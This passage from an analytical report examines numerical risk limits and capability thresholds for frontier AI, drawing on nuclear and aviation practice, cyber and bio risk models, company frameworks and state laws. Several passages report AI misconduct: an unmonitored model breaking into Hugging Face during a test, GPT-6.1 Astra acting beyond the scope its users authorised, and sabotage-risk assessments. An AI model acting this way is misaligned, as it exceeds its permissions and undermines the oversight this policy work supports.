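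10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹

The limit therefore covers one failure condition, not the whole flight, and it doesn't cover accidents caused by bad weather or pilot error alone.

No manufacturer can fly the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to confirm this rate directly, so engineers list the ways each system could fail, identify the combinations of faults that would cause a catastrophe, and multiply the probabilities of the individual faults. Suppose a control system has two channels, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during an hour of flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both channels is 10⁻¹⁰, well within the limit. If 1 percent of failures disable both channels at once, the chance is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit.

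Aircraft manufacturers must search for shared causes of failure, such as a fire that could burn through both sets of redundant wires. Aviation's version of defence in depth is the rule that no single failure can be allowed to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. For software, regulators ask for evidence of a rigorous development process instead of a failure probability that no test could confirm.

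If an average flight lasts two hours, Price's figures for commercial flights imply roughly one serious accident per 25 million flight-hours. This rate is lower than the target for system failures alone, even though it includes accidents with other causes. But a low overall rate doesn't show that each of 100 separate conditions meets its own limit.

The Boeing 737 MAX missed the standard by a wide margin. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, before the type had made a million flights. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, so its safety assessment rated the failure as less than catastrophic, and the limit of one in a billion for catastrophic failures did not apply.

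### What makes a limit usable

Reactor and aircraft designs stay much the same for decades, so evidence about a design remains relevant long enough to be worth collecting. Disasters are rare in both industries, but pumps, valves and sensors fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, which are the starting point for calculating the risk of a disaster. These calculations are much less reliable for human decisions and new software. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the use of established risk-management methods for advanced AI as still comparatively limited. AI also has no numerical risk limits in general use comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

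The regulators can also check what they are told. NRC inspectors work at every US nuclear power plant, and a programme required by Congress examines operating events for signs of a more serious accident. Access isn't enough if the regulator leaves the checking to someone else. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and the agency's own specialists did not fully understand the software involved in the crashes.

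## Turning a risk limit into an AI capability threshold

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its safety goals mainly to decide which rules power plants need, rather than to judge each plant by its calculated risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI. A regulator, or the developer if no regulator does so, first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then model how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and look for the level of capability at which the risk would reach that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer relies mainly on capability tests to decide whether a system needs more safeguards.

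The main reason for using capability thresholds is that test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. AI has caused few accidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to misuse them. A company that had to present a risk estimate below the limit before every release would also have an incentive to underestimate the risk.

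Capability thresholds set without a risk limit can be badly placed. Developers who ask only whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and not how likely that is, may restrict systems that pose little danger. They may also accept far more risk from one ability than from another without noticing. Choosing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it later finds is acceptable.

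Koessler and colleagues don't want either the risk threshold or the capability threshold to settle a decision alone while risk estimates are so unreliable. A company could keep a capability threshold that conflicts with its risk model if it had good reason to distrust the model. This is sensible, but it weakens the protection against motivated reasoning, because a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an uncertain estimate. They suggest that a regulator could have a veto when a system exceeds the risk threshold, which would help.

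### Choosing the limit

Other industries offer no standard limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶, for moving dangerous substances in the UK, to 10⁻¹¹, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. That range spans five orders of magnitude, more than the gap between the analysts in the release example. Regulators could instead weigh costs against benefits, but few have done so systematically. Maritime regulators used aviation to derive an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit, with airline revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it misses much of the value of scientific advances.

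How strict a limit is also depends on how many hazards it covers. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the previous total of 90 in a million. If a limit of 10⁻⁴ is split equally among ten kinds of AI catastrophe, the limit for each is 10⁻⁵.

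The baseline matters as much, because if each release may add 10⁻⁵ to the risk from the systems already available, ten releases can add 10⁻⁴ without any of them breaking the rule. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that comparing new systems with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. They prefer to compare new systems with what people can do without AI.

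### A worked threshold

Suppose that AI systems take a test of some dangerous ability. At a score of 100, the median estimate of the yearly probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶, and every further 10 points multiplies it by ten:

log₁₀(median risk) = −6 + (score − 100) / 10

If the risk limit is 10⁻⁴ and applies to the median estimate, the capability threshold is 120. But the analysts are unsure of the risk at any given score, and a regulator might apply the limit to the mean or the 95th percentile instead. With a spread of s orders of magnitude, the mean is 1.15s² orders of magnitude above the median and the 95th percentile is 1.645s orders of magnitude above it, as in the earlier section on combining estimates. Each order of magnitude above the median lowers the threshold by 10 points.

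| The limit applies to | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Mean | 117 | 108 | 78 |
| 95th percentile | 112 | 104 | 87 |

(For s = 2, the mean counts any probability above 1 as exactly 1.)

With s = 1, a system that scores 120 has an even chance of exceeding the limit. At 108 the chance is about 1 in 8, and at 104 it is 1 in 20. Under a limit on the mean, research that cut s from 1 to 0.5 would raise the threshold by about 9 points. That gives developers a reason to fund such research, but also to claim more confidence than they have.

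Suppose the system in the release example scored 100, and all four analysts accept the tenfold rise in risk per 10 points. Their estimates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² would put the threshold at 120, 110, 100 and 80. Somebody still has to settle that 40-point disagreement before setting the threshold. The advantage of a threshold is that the analysts can argue about it once, before they know which company's product it will delay.

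### False alarms and missed alarms

Test scores contain errors too. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 5 points, which corresponds to half an order of magnitude of risk. If it is unrelated to the analysts' other uncertainty, and the developer had no strong expectation of the score beforehand, the total spread is:

√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12

The threshold falls from 108 to about 106 if the limit applies to the mean, and from 104 to about 102 if it applies to the 95th percentile. It stays at 120 if the limit applies to the median.

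Some test error is systematic. Jackson and colleagues point out that tests often underestimate what determined attackers can do when they combine a model's output with their own tools. If attackers can score 10 points higher with a system than the testers did, the threshold should be 10 points lower.

The choice between the median, the mean and a percentile may look technical, but it implies a judgment about costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, in which the developer holds back a system whose risk is below the limit. Let M be the cost of a missed alarm, in which it releases a system whose risk is above the limit. The developer should hold back when:

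P(above the limit) × M > P(below the limit) × F

This is true when P(above the limit) is greater than F / (F + M). With the test error included, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a missed alarm compared with a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A tenth as much | 135 |
| The same | 120 |
| 10 times as much | 105 |
| 19 times as much | 102 |
| 100 times as much | 94 |

A regulator who applies the limit to the 95th percentile implicitly treats a missed alarm as 19 times as bad as a false one, while one who applies it to the median treats them as equally bad. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for harms that are larger or harder to reverse, which would rule out the median for a catastrophe.

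In the release example, a needless year of waiting costs about 1 billion dollars, and releasing costs a net 9 billion on the highest estimate. This 9 to 1 ratio would put the threshold at about 106. But the calculation treats every breach of the limit as equally bad, and a system whose risk is 100 times the limit is much worse than one just over it. A developer that trusted its whole risk curve would do better to compare expected losses directly.

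### Estimating the link between scores and risk

The tenfold rise for every 10 points is invented. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes six steps for estimating how risk actually changes with test scores. Analysts define a scenario, break it down into a model, estimate the risk without AI, choose test scores that indicate danger, estimate how much risk AI adds at those scores, and combine the results.

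The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine types of cyberattack. The team divides each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. They then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each successful attack does.

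The method requires three values for each quantity instead of one, so the result is a range. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value for every quantity, combines them and records the answer. Suppose each of the four quantities has a 90 percent range that extends a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of 9 either way, which corresponds to s ≈ 0.58. If the errors all go in the same direction, the factor is 81 and s is about 1.16. In the worked example, with a perfect test and a limit on the mean, this increase in s alone would lower the threshold from 116 to about 104.

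Barrett and colleagues consulted a Delphi panel of human experts about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. According to Anterola and colleagues, this is the only one of the nine scenarios in which people checked the estimates of AI's effect. Multiplying the probabilities of the scenario's successive steps gives attackers an 8.4 percent chance of completing an attack. When Anterola and colleagues varied the probabilities of just two steps, the result ranged from about 5 to 12 percent.

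Few people know both AI and the relevant type of attack well, and expert panels are expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that both studies explored using language models as simulated experts. It also cites research in which language models gave informative starting probabilities but were unreliable in some respects. Simulated experts could make it cheap to estimate every quantity in a risk model, but ten answers from one language model are not independent, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

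*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that human experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure and overestimate how likely it is compared with more common dangers.

### A common threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive minimum thresholds that all the leading developers could share. For cyberattacks, they start from the estimate that cybercrime costs the world 500 billion dollars a year and divide it among ten types of attack. Ransomware against large companies, for example, accounts for 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of 4 million dollars each:

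50,000 × 0.5 × 4 million = 100 billion dollars

They then assume that public access to a system as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of these would succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × 4 million = 12 billion dollars

Across all ten types, the added harm is 67.9 billion dollars a year. To keep it below 1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to 1 / 67.9, or about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. Because the added harm is proportional to the starting estimate of 500 billion, the required exposure changes at the two ends of that estimate's 90 percent interval:

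| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | Harm added by public access | Highest exposure that keeps added harm to 1 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion dollars | 13.6 billion dollars | 7.4% |
| 500 billion dollars | 67.9 billion dollars | 1.5% |
| 1 trillion dollars | 135.8 billion dollars | 0.74% |

The 1 billion comes from the state laws' definition of a catastrophe, which counts damage from a single incident. Most of the 67.9 billion comes from a very large number of small crimes, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

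The total cost of cybercrime comes from outside research, and the 60 percent success rate comes from tests on a simulated company network. Nearly everything else is the team's own guess, including the division among types of attack, the extra attempts, most of the success rates and the exposure each form of access allows. The team assumed that giving access only to vetted customers would reduce exposure to between 0.1 and 9 percent, depending on how sophisticated the attackers are. Under that assumption, the added harm is 320 million dollars, which is below the limit. If vetting worked only a third as well as assumed, the harm would be close to 1 billion dollars. The study is therefore weak evidence that vetting is enough, and much stronger evidence that its effect needs to be measured.

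The calculation also assumes that AI adds attacks without making existing attackers more successful. If AI raised their success rate from 50 to 60 percent, ransomware against large companies alone would cost another 20 billion dollars. The calculation also leaves out AI that helps defenders, which would reduce the harm. But Anterola and colleagues show that even if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from the less sophisticated attacks, about 18 billion dollars of added harm would remain, so exposure would still have to fall to around 5.5 percent.

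Their conclusion that unrestricted public access exceeds the limit therefore holds even if these inputs contain large errors. It is less useful for choosing a capability threshold, because the calculation doesn't show the level of ability at which the added harm would first reach the limit of 1 billion dollars. The network test results affect only two of the ten types of attack, and those two together contribute 18 billion dollars. With both set to zero, the added harm is still 49.9 billion, about 50 times the limit. Anterola and colleagues accept that their proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

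### One success in ten attempts

They instead propose that stronger safeguards should start when a system can complete the whole 32-step simulated attack. Developers would run a fixed number of trials, each with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Fixing the budget matters because success rises with the number of tokens, and researchers have found no point at which it stops rising. A system that fails every trial at 100 million tokens might succeed for an attacker who can pay for more.

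To prevent a single chance result from deciding the matter, the rule uses a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range for a success rate estimated from a limited number of trials. The alarm goes off when the lower end of the interval is above zero. Unfortunately, this adds no protection. If k of n trials succeed, the lower end of a 95 percent interval is the success rate at which k or more successes would have a 2.5 percent chance. With a single success in ten trials:

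1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025
p ≈ 0.0025

The lower end is 0.25 percent. One success in any number of trials puts it above zero, because a system with a success rate of exactly zero could never succeed. The rule is therefore the same as "any success triggers the alarm".

A stricter rule would guard against chance, but would miss more dangerous systems. Suppose the regulator wants to catch systems that succeed 10 percent of the time and ignore those that succeed 1 percent of the time:

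| Rule | False alarm at a true rate of 1% | Missed alarm at a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 | 10% | 35% |
| At least 2 successes in 10 | 0.4% | 74% |
| At least 3 successes in 10 | 0.01% | 93% |
| At least 2 successes in 50 | 9% | 3% |

With only ten trials, the proposed rule is the best of the three if missed alarms are the greater worry, even though its statistical justification fails. More trials would help much more than a different cutoff. Ten failures in a row are also weaker evidence of safety than Anterola and colleagues suggest. They list two systems that failed all ten trials as having a success rate below 5 percent, but at 95 percent confidence that result rules out only rates above about 26 percent.

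Small counts are unreliable in other ways too. According to Anterola and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 trials, and later reported 6 of 10. Both counts trigger the proposed alarm. But if the rule required the lower end of the interval to be above 10 percent, only the second count would trigger it, because the lower end is 6.7 percent for 3 successes and 26 percent for 6.

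### Why there is no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues used the same approach for biological weapons but concluded that they couldn't defend any number. Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to check their estimates against records of attempts, successes and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to have left a useful record of any of these, so every input would be an expert's guess.

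The team divided an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. They found no test that covers all six stages, that outside groups have validated, and that the best systems don't already pass easily. Some tests of planning knowledge are too easy for leading systems, and the team found no agreed way to test AI's effect on preparing and delivering a weapon.

The probabilities of the stages multiply, so the effect of a model's help depends on which stage it improves. If a group already has an 80 percent chance of planning an attack correctly, perfect advice on planning can multiply its overall chance of success by at most 1.25. If it has a 1 percent chance of preparing the agent properly, help that raises this to 10 percent makes overall success ten times as likely. Some stages also have alternative routes. If there are three independent ways to obtain an agent, each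 with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27 percent, so a risk model that includes only one route understates the danger.

Anthropic has run trials of how much its systems help people write laboratory protocols. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 the company had set in advance. The trials were small, and the published figures have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to be confident whether the true effect was above or below 2.

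The team described what a threshold would look like if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would be crossed if the 90th percentile of the increase in an attack's chance of success passed a set level, such as a doubling, and if the increase came from the stages that are now hardest. The team's refusal to choose a number until that evidence exists seems right, since a made-up figure could falsely reassure people. But a developer still has to decide whether to release its next system, and will need a provisional rule.

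For AI that speeds up AI research, the team had no specific path to harm that it could model, so it based the threshold on the companies' own policies. It proposed an alarm when a company's progress is at least five times its past trend for at least three months. On an index of test results, Mythos Preview had improved on Anthropic's earlier systems at about 2.7 times the trend, well below the alarm level. This rule is easy to check, but it isn't based on a risk limit, and nobody has shown that progress at four times the trend would be safe.

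### Updating a threshold with a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues object to treating a capability threshold as a strict dividing line. In the worked example, a system that scores 121 is only about 1.6 times as risky as one that scores 119, but only the first exceeds a threshold of 120. They also criticise companies for using words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them. Instead of a single threshold, they recommend calculating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose points are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. Analysts assign probabilities to each quantity for every combination of values its causes can take, and update the whole network when they get evidence about any part of it.

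In a small invented example network, there is a 20 percent chance before any tests that a system is highly capable of cyberattacks. A test is positive for 90 percent of highly capable systems and 10 percent of the others. Criminals have a 50 percent chance of adopting the system widely if it is highly capable and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. The yearly chance of a serious attack is 2 percent if they adopt it widely and 0.1 percent if they don't.

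| Evidence | Chance that the system is highly capable | Yearly chance of a serious attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.44% |
| Positive test | 69% | 0.82% |
| Negative test | 3% | 0.31% |
| Negative test, but criminals widely adopt the system | 12% | 2% |

If the limit is 0.5 percent, a positive test is enough to require more safeguards. News that criminals are using the system is also enough, even after a negative test, but a capability threshold based only on the test would miss it. Jackson and colleagues use phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or sending money, to show how analysts can turn a general worry into quantities they can measure and track.

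A network also makes disagreements easier to locate, because two analysts can compare their probabilities one at a time. But someone has to supply those probabilities, and even this small network needs seven. Only the two that describe the test are easy to check. The number grows quickly as analysts add detail. An event with five possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 32 probabilities, and there may be no data for most of them.

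## How AI developers and lawmakers set and apply thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy with capability thresholds for catastrophic risks. None of the companies attaches a probability of harm to its thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how much risk each company would accept.

### The companies' thresholds

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A system crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons whose consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The third covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth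 covers systems that automate research, including AI research.

Anthropic no longer lists in advance the tests it will use to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold. Instead, its experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer judge whether the assessment is adequate. If the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends largely on their judgment.

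Only the research threshold has a numerical test, which measures progress rather than danger. A system crosses it if the system could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

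In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This doesn't settle whether they had crossed the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI restored that pace. Under a clarification from July, Anthropic would not count this doubling as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration.

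The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels for each type of hazard. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High system. For a Critical system, it must also do so during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't define "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide.

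The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A system reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if the help it gives people with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm combines the probability of harm with its size, as a risk threshold would, but the company gives no figure for either. Because tests are uncertain, the company also sets an alert threshold that should trigger a response before a system reaches the critical level.

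### The "cannot rule out" rule

Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a developer with inconclusive test results treats a system as dangerous until the evidence shows that it is clearly below the threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applied this rule by letting a system keep the weaker safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

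The rule also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly. If it required safeguards only after someone had proved a system dangerous, a developer could avoid them by testing badly.

No test can rule out an ability completely, so someone has to decide how small a chance is acceptable. The answer should depend on the cost of the safeguards. In the release example, waiting a year costs $1 billion and is worthwhile if the highest estimate has more than about 10 percent of the weight. If a $200 million filter could remove the danger immediately, the developer should use it when that weight is above about 1.6 percent. The developer should therefore require stronger evidence of safety to skip the filter than to skip the delay.

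The two companies have made several important decisions when they were unsure about a system's abilities or behaviour:

| Date | System | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applied stricter safeguards | It couldn't rule out significant help with weapons |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as High for biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
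| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as High for cyberattacks | Precaution |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI paused some work and strengthened controls | It couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI rated it Critical and restricted its release | Further tests of its cyber ability |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the planned release | Unreliable behaviour in internal tests |

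The companies explained these decisions by what the systems could do or how they behaved, not by an estimated probability of catastrophe. They also published some test results. In one of Anthropic's trials for Claude Opus 4, people had to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed its threshold, but it considered the result too close to rule that out. The stricter safeguards included filters on dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

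Anthropic responded differently to a later doubt, about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it determined that the model had not, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic 2026). It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work, and judged that risk "very low but not negligible". That phrase could describe at least three of the four estimates in the release example, yet further precautions would be worth taking at some of those estimates and not at others.

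The classification mattered less because Anthropic had already promised a report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and crossing the threshold would have required a similar one. A developer can sometimes avoid arguing about whether a system crosses a threshold by taking the required precautions anyway.

### From suspicion to restricted release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of the rule in use. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as preliminary. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the system met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them,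 without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before strengthening its controls, it would have gone several weeks without the added protection.

The company released Astra two days later. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated* reports that OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would also block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies trying to fix security flaws.

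A "cannot rule out" rule determines when a developer must add safeguards, but the developer must still judge whether they are good enough. At the highest estimate in the release example, safeguards would have to prevent more than nine in ten catastrophes to bring the risk below break-even. OpenAI released a system at its highest danger level because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Without a stated risk limit, outsiders have no fixed standard for checking that judgment.

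The rule also can't help if nobody suspects a danger. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 percent to the computing they need. It also announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

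OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra more for its behaviour than for its ability. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites it as an example of a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A capability threshold alone would not catch this problem, since a less capable model could also fail to follow its instructions.

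OpenAI has begun to apply the burden of proof earlier in a model's development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI is hard. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before release to outsiders.

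### Marginal risk and total risk

A developer can also justify a release by its marginal risk. Suppose a rival's system already creates a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe, and the developer's release would raise this to 1.01 in 100. The increase is 1 in 10,000, for an expected loss of 100 million dollars. If the release is worth 1 billion dollars, holding it back would give up that benefit and leave 99 percent of the danger in place. Marginal risk is the right measure for this decision if the developer can't affect its rival.

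The marginal-risk argument can fail when rivals apply it to each other. Suppose two developers each have a dangerous system, and releasing one or both creates a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. If each developer expects the other to release, both calculate a marginal risk of zero and go ahead. Their combined benefit is at most 2 billion dollars, while the expected loss is 10 billion. A regulator that could stop both should consider the total risk.

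A marginal test can also let total risk build up over many releases, and it builds up faster when each allowed increase is a percentage of the previous system's risk. If each new system is allowed to be 20 percent riskier than the last, 13 releases can raise the risk more than tenfold. Starting from 1 in 100,000, the risk could pass the release example's break-even point of 1 in 1,000 after 26 releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

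Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as comparing the risks its systems pose with those that other systems "unavoidably" pose. A rival's release may be avoidable, though, through regulation or an agreement. If Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal argument while the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how its systems compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the decision. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Reporting both marginal and absolute risk seems better than reporting only one, because readers can then see the total rising even when each release adds little.

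### Commitments that depend on competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unconditional pledge in version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

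The new policy still commits Anthropic to delays in two situations, both involving models that cross its AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind.

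These conditions reverse the burden of proof in a "cannot rule out" rule, under which doubt about a model leads to more caution. If Anthropic is unsure about its competitors, it is no longer bound by its commitment to delay, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi criticises Anthropic's broader strategy of staying at the front of the industry to encourage better safety practices. He argues that the strategy also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate". His criticism applies to the February change because Anthropic's reason for not pausing unilaterally depends on the assumption that staying at the front makes the industry safer.

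Other developers have similar clauses. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a risky model without strong safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks have changed and that its protections remain strong. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

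Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. By 30 November 2026 it had paused the general release of new frontier models and put off starting to train its next one by at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company described the delay as proactive and not a response to an incident. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The company was willing to accept some disadvantages alone, but it chose the timing and length itself, and nobody could have predicted either from its policy.

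### Scoring the companies on risk tolerance

The research organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025, before Anthropic's change. The assessment scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria covering how they identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk. The criteria came from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, the team gave a score, its reasons and suggestions for improvement.

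Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, so companies had few good examples of a risk limit to copy. SaferAI wanted them to state both a probability and a severity, but they often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas.

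The scores measure written commitments, which can differ from what companies do. They also involve subjective judgment, and the benchmark came from an earlier proposal by one of the study's co-authors. But the finding about risk tolerance doesn't depend much on the scoring weights, because it applies to every company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices can change the risk. This is a good reason not to treat one probability as permanent, but developers can still use probabilities by estimating the risk with and without each safeguard. SaferAI argues for stating a limit because doing so makes any later weakening visible.

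### What the law requires

California's SB 53 applies its thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage to a single incident, and counts only foreseeable and material risks. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. The law sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for the probability at which a risk becomes material.

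Large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Each developer therefore sets its own acceptable level of risk, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. This gives developers a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break. The maximum fine is only a thousandth of what the developer in the release example would gain by releasing early.

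Anthropic doesn't use the state's definition in its main policy and covers its legal duties in separate documents. The difference in scale is large: COVID-19 caused more than 7 million reported deaths, over 100,000 times the number of deaths in the law's definition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same limits. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and courts could eventually have decided what counted as unreasonable. Later amendments replaced that ban with duties close to California's, so New York also lets developers decide what probability of critical harm is acceptable.

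ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can punish a company for past conduct, but it is a slow way to decide how much risk the next release may carry.

The European Union asks developers to decide more explicitly whether a risk is acceptable. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who can show compliance by signing a code of practice. For each systemic risk, the code requires them to define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must then explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. They may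 continue developing or selling the model only if they find the risk acceptable.

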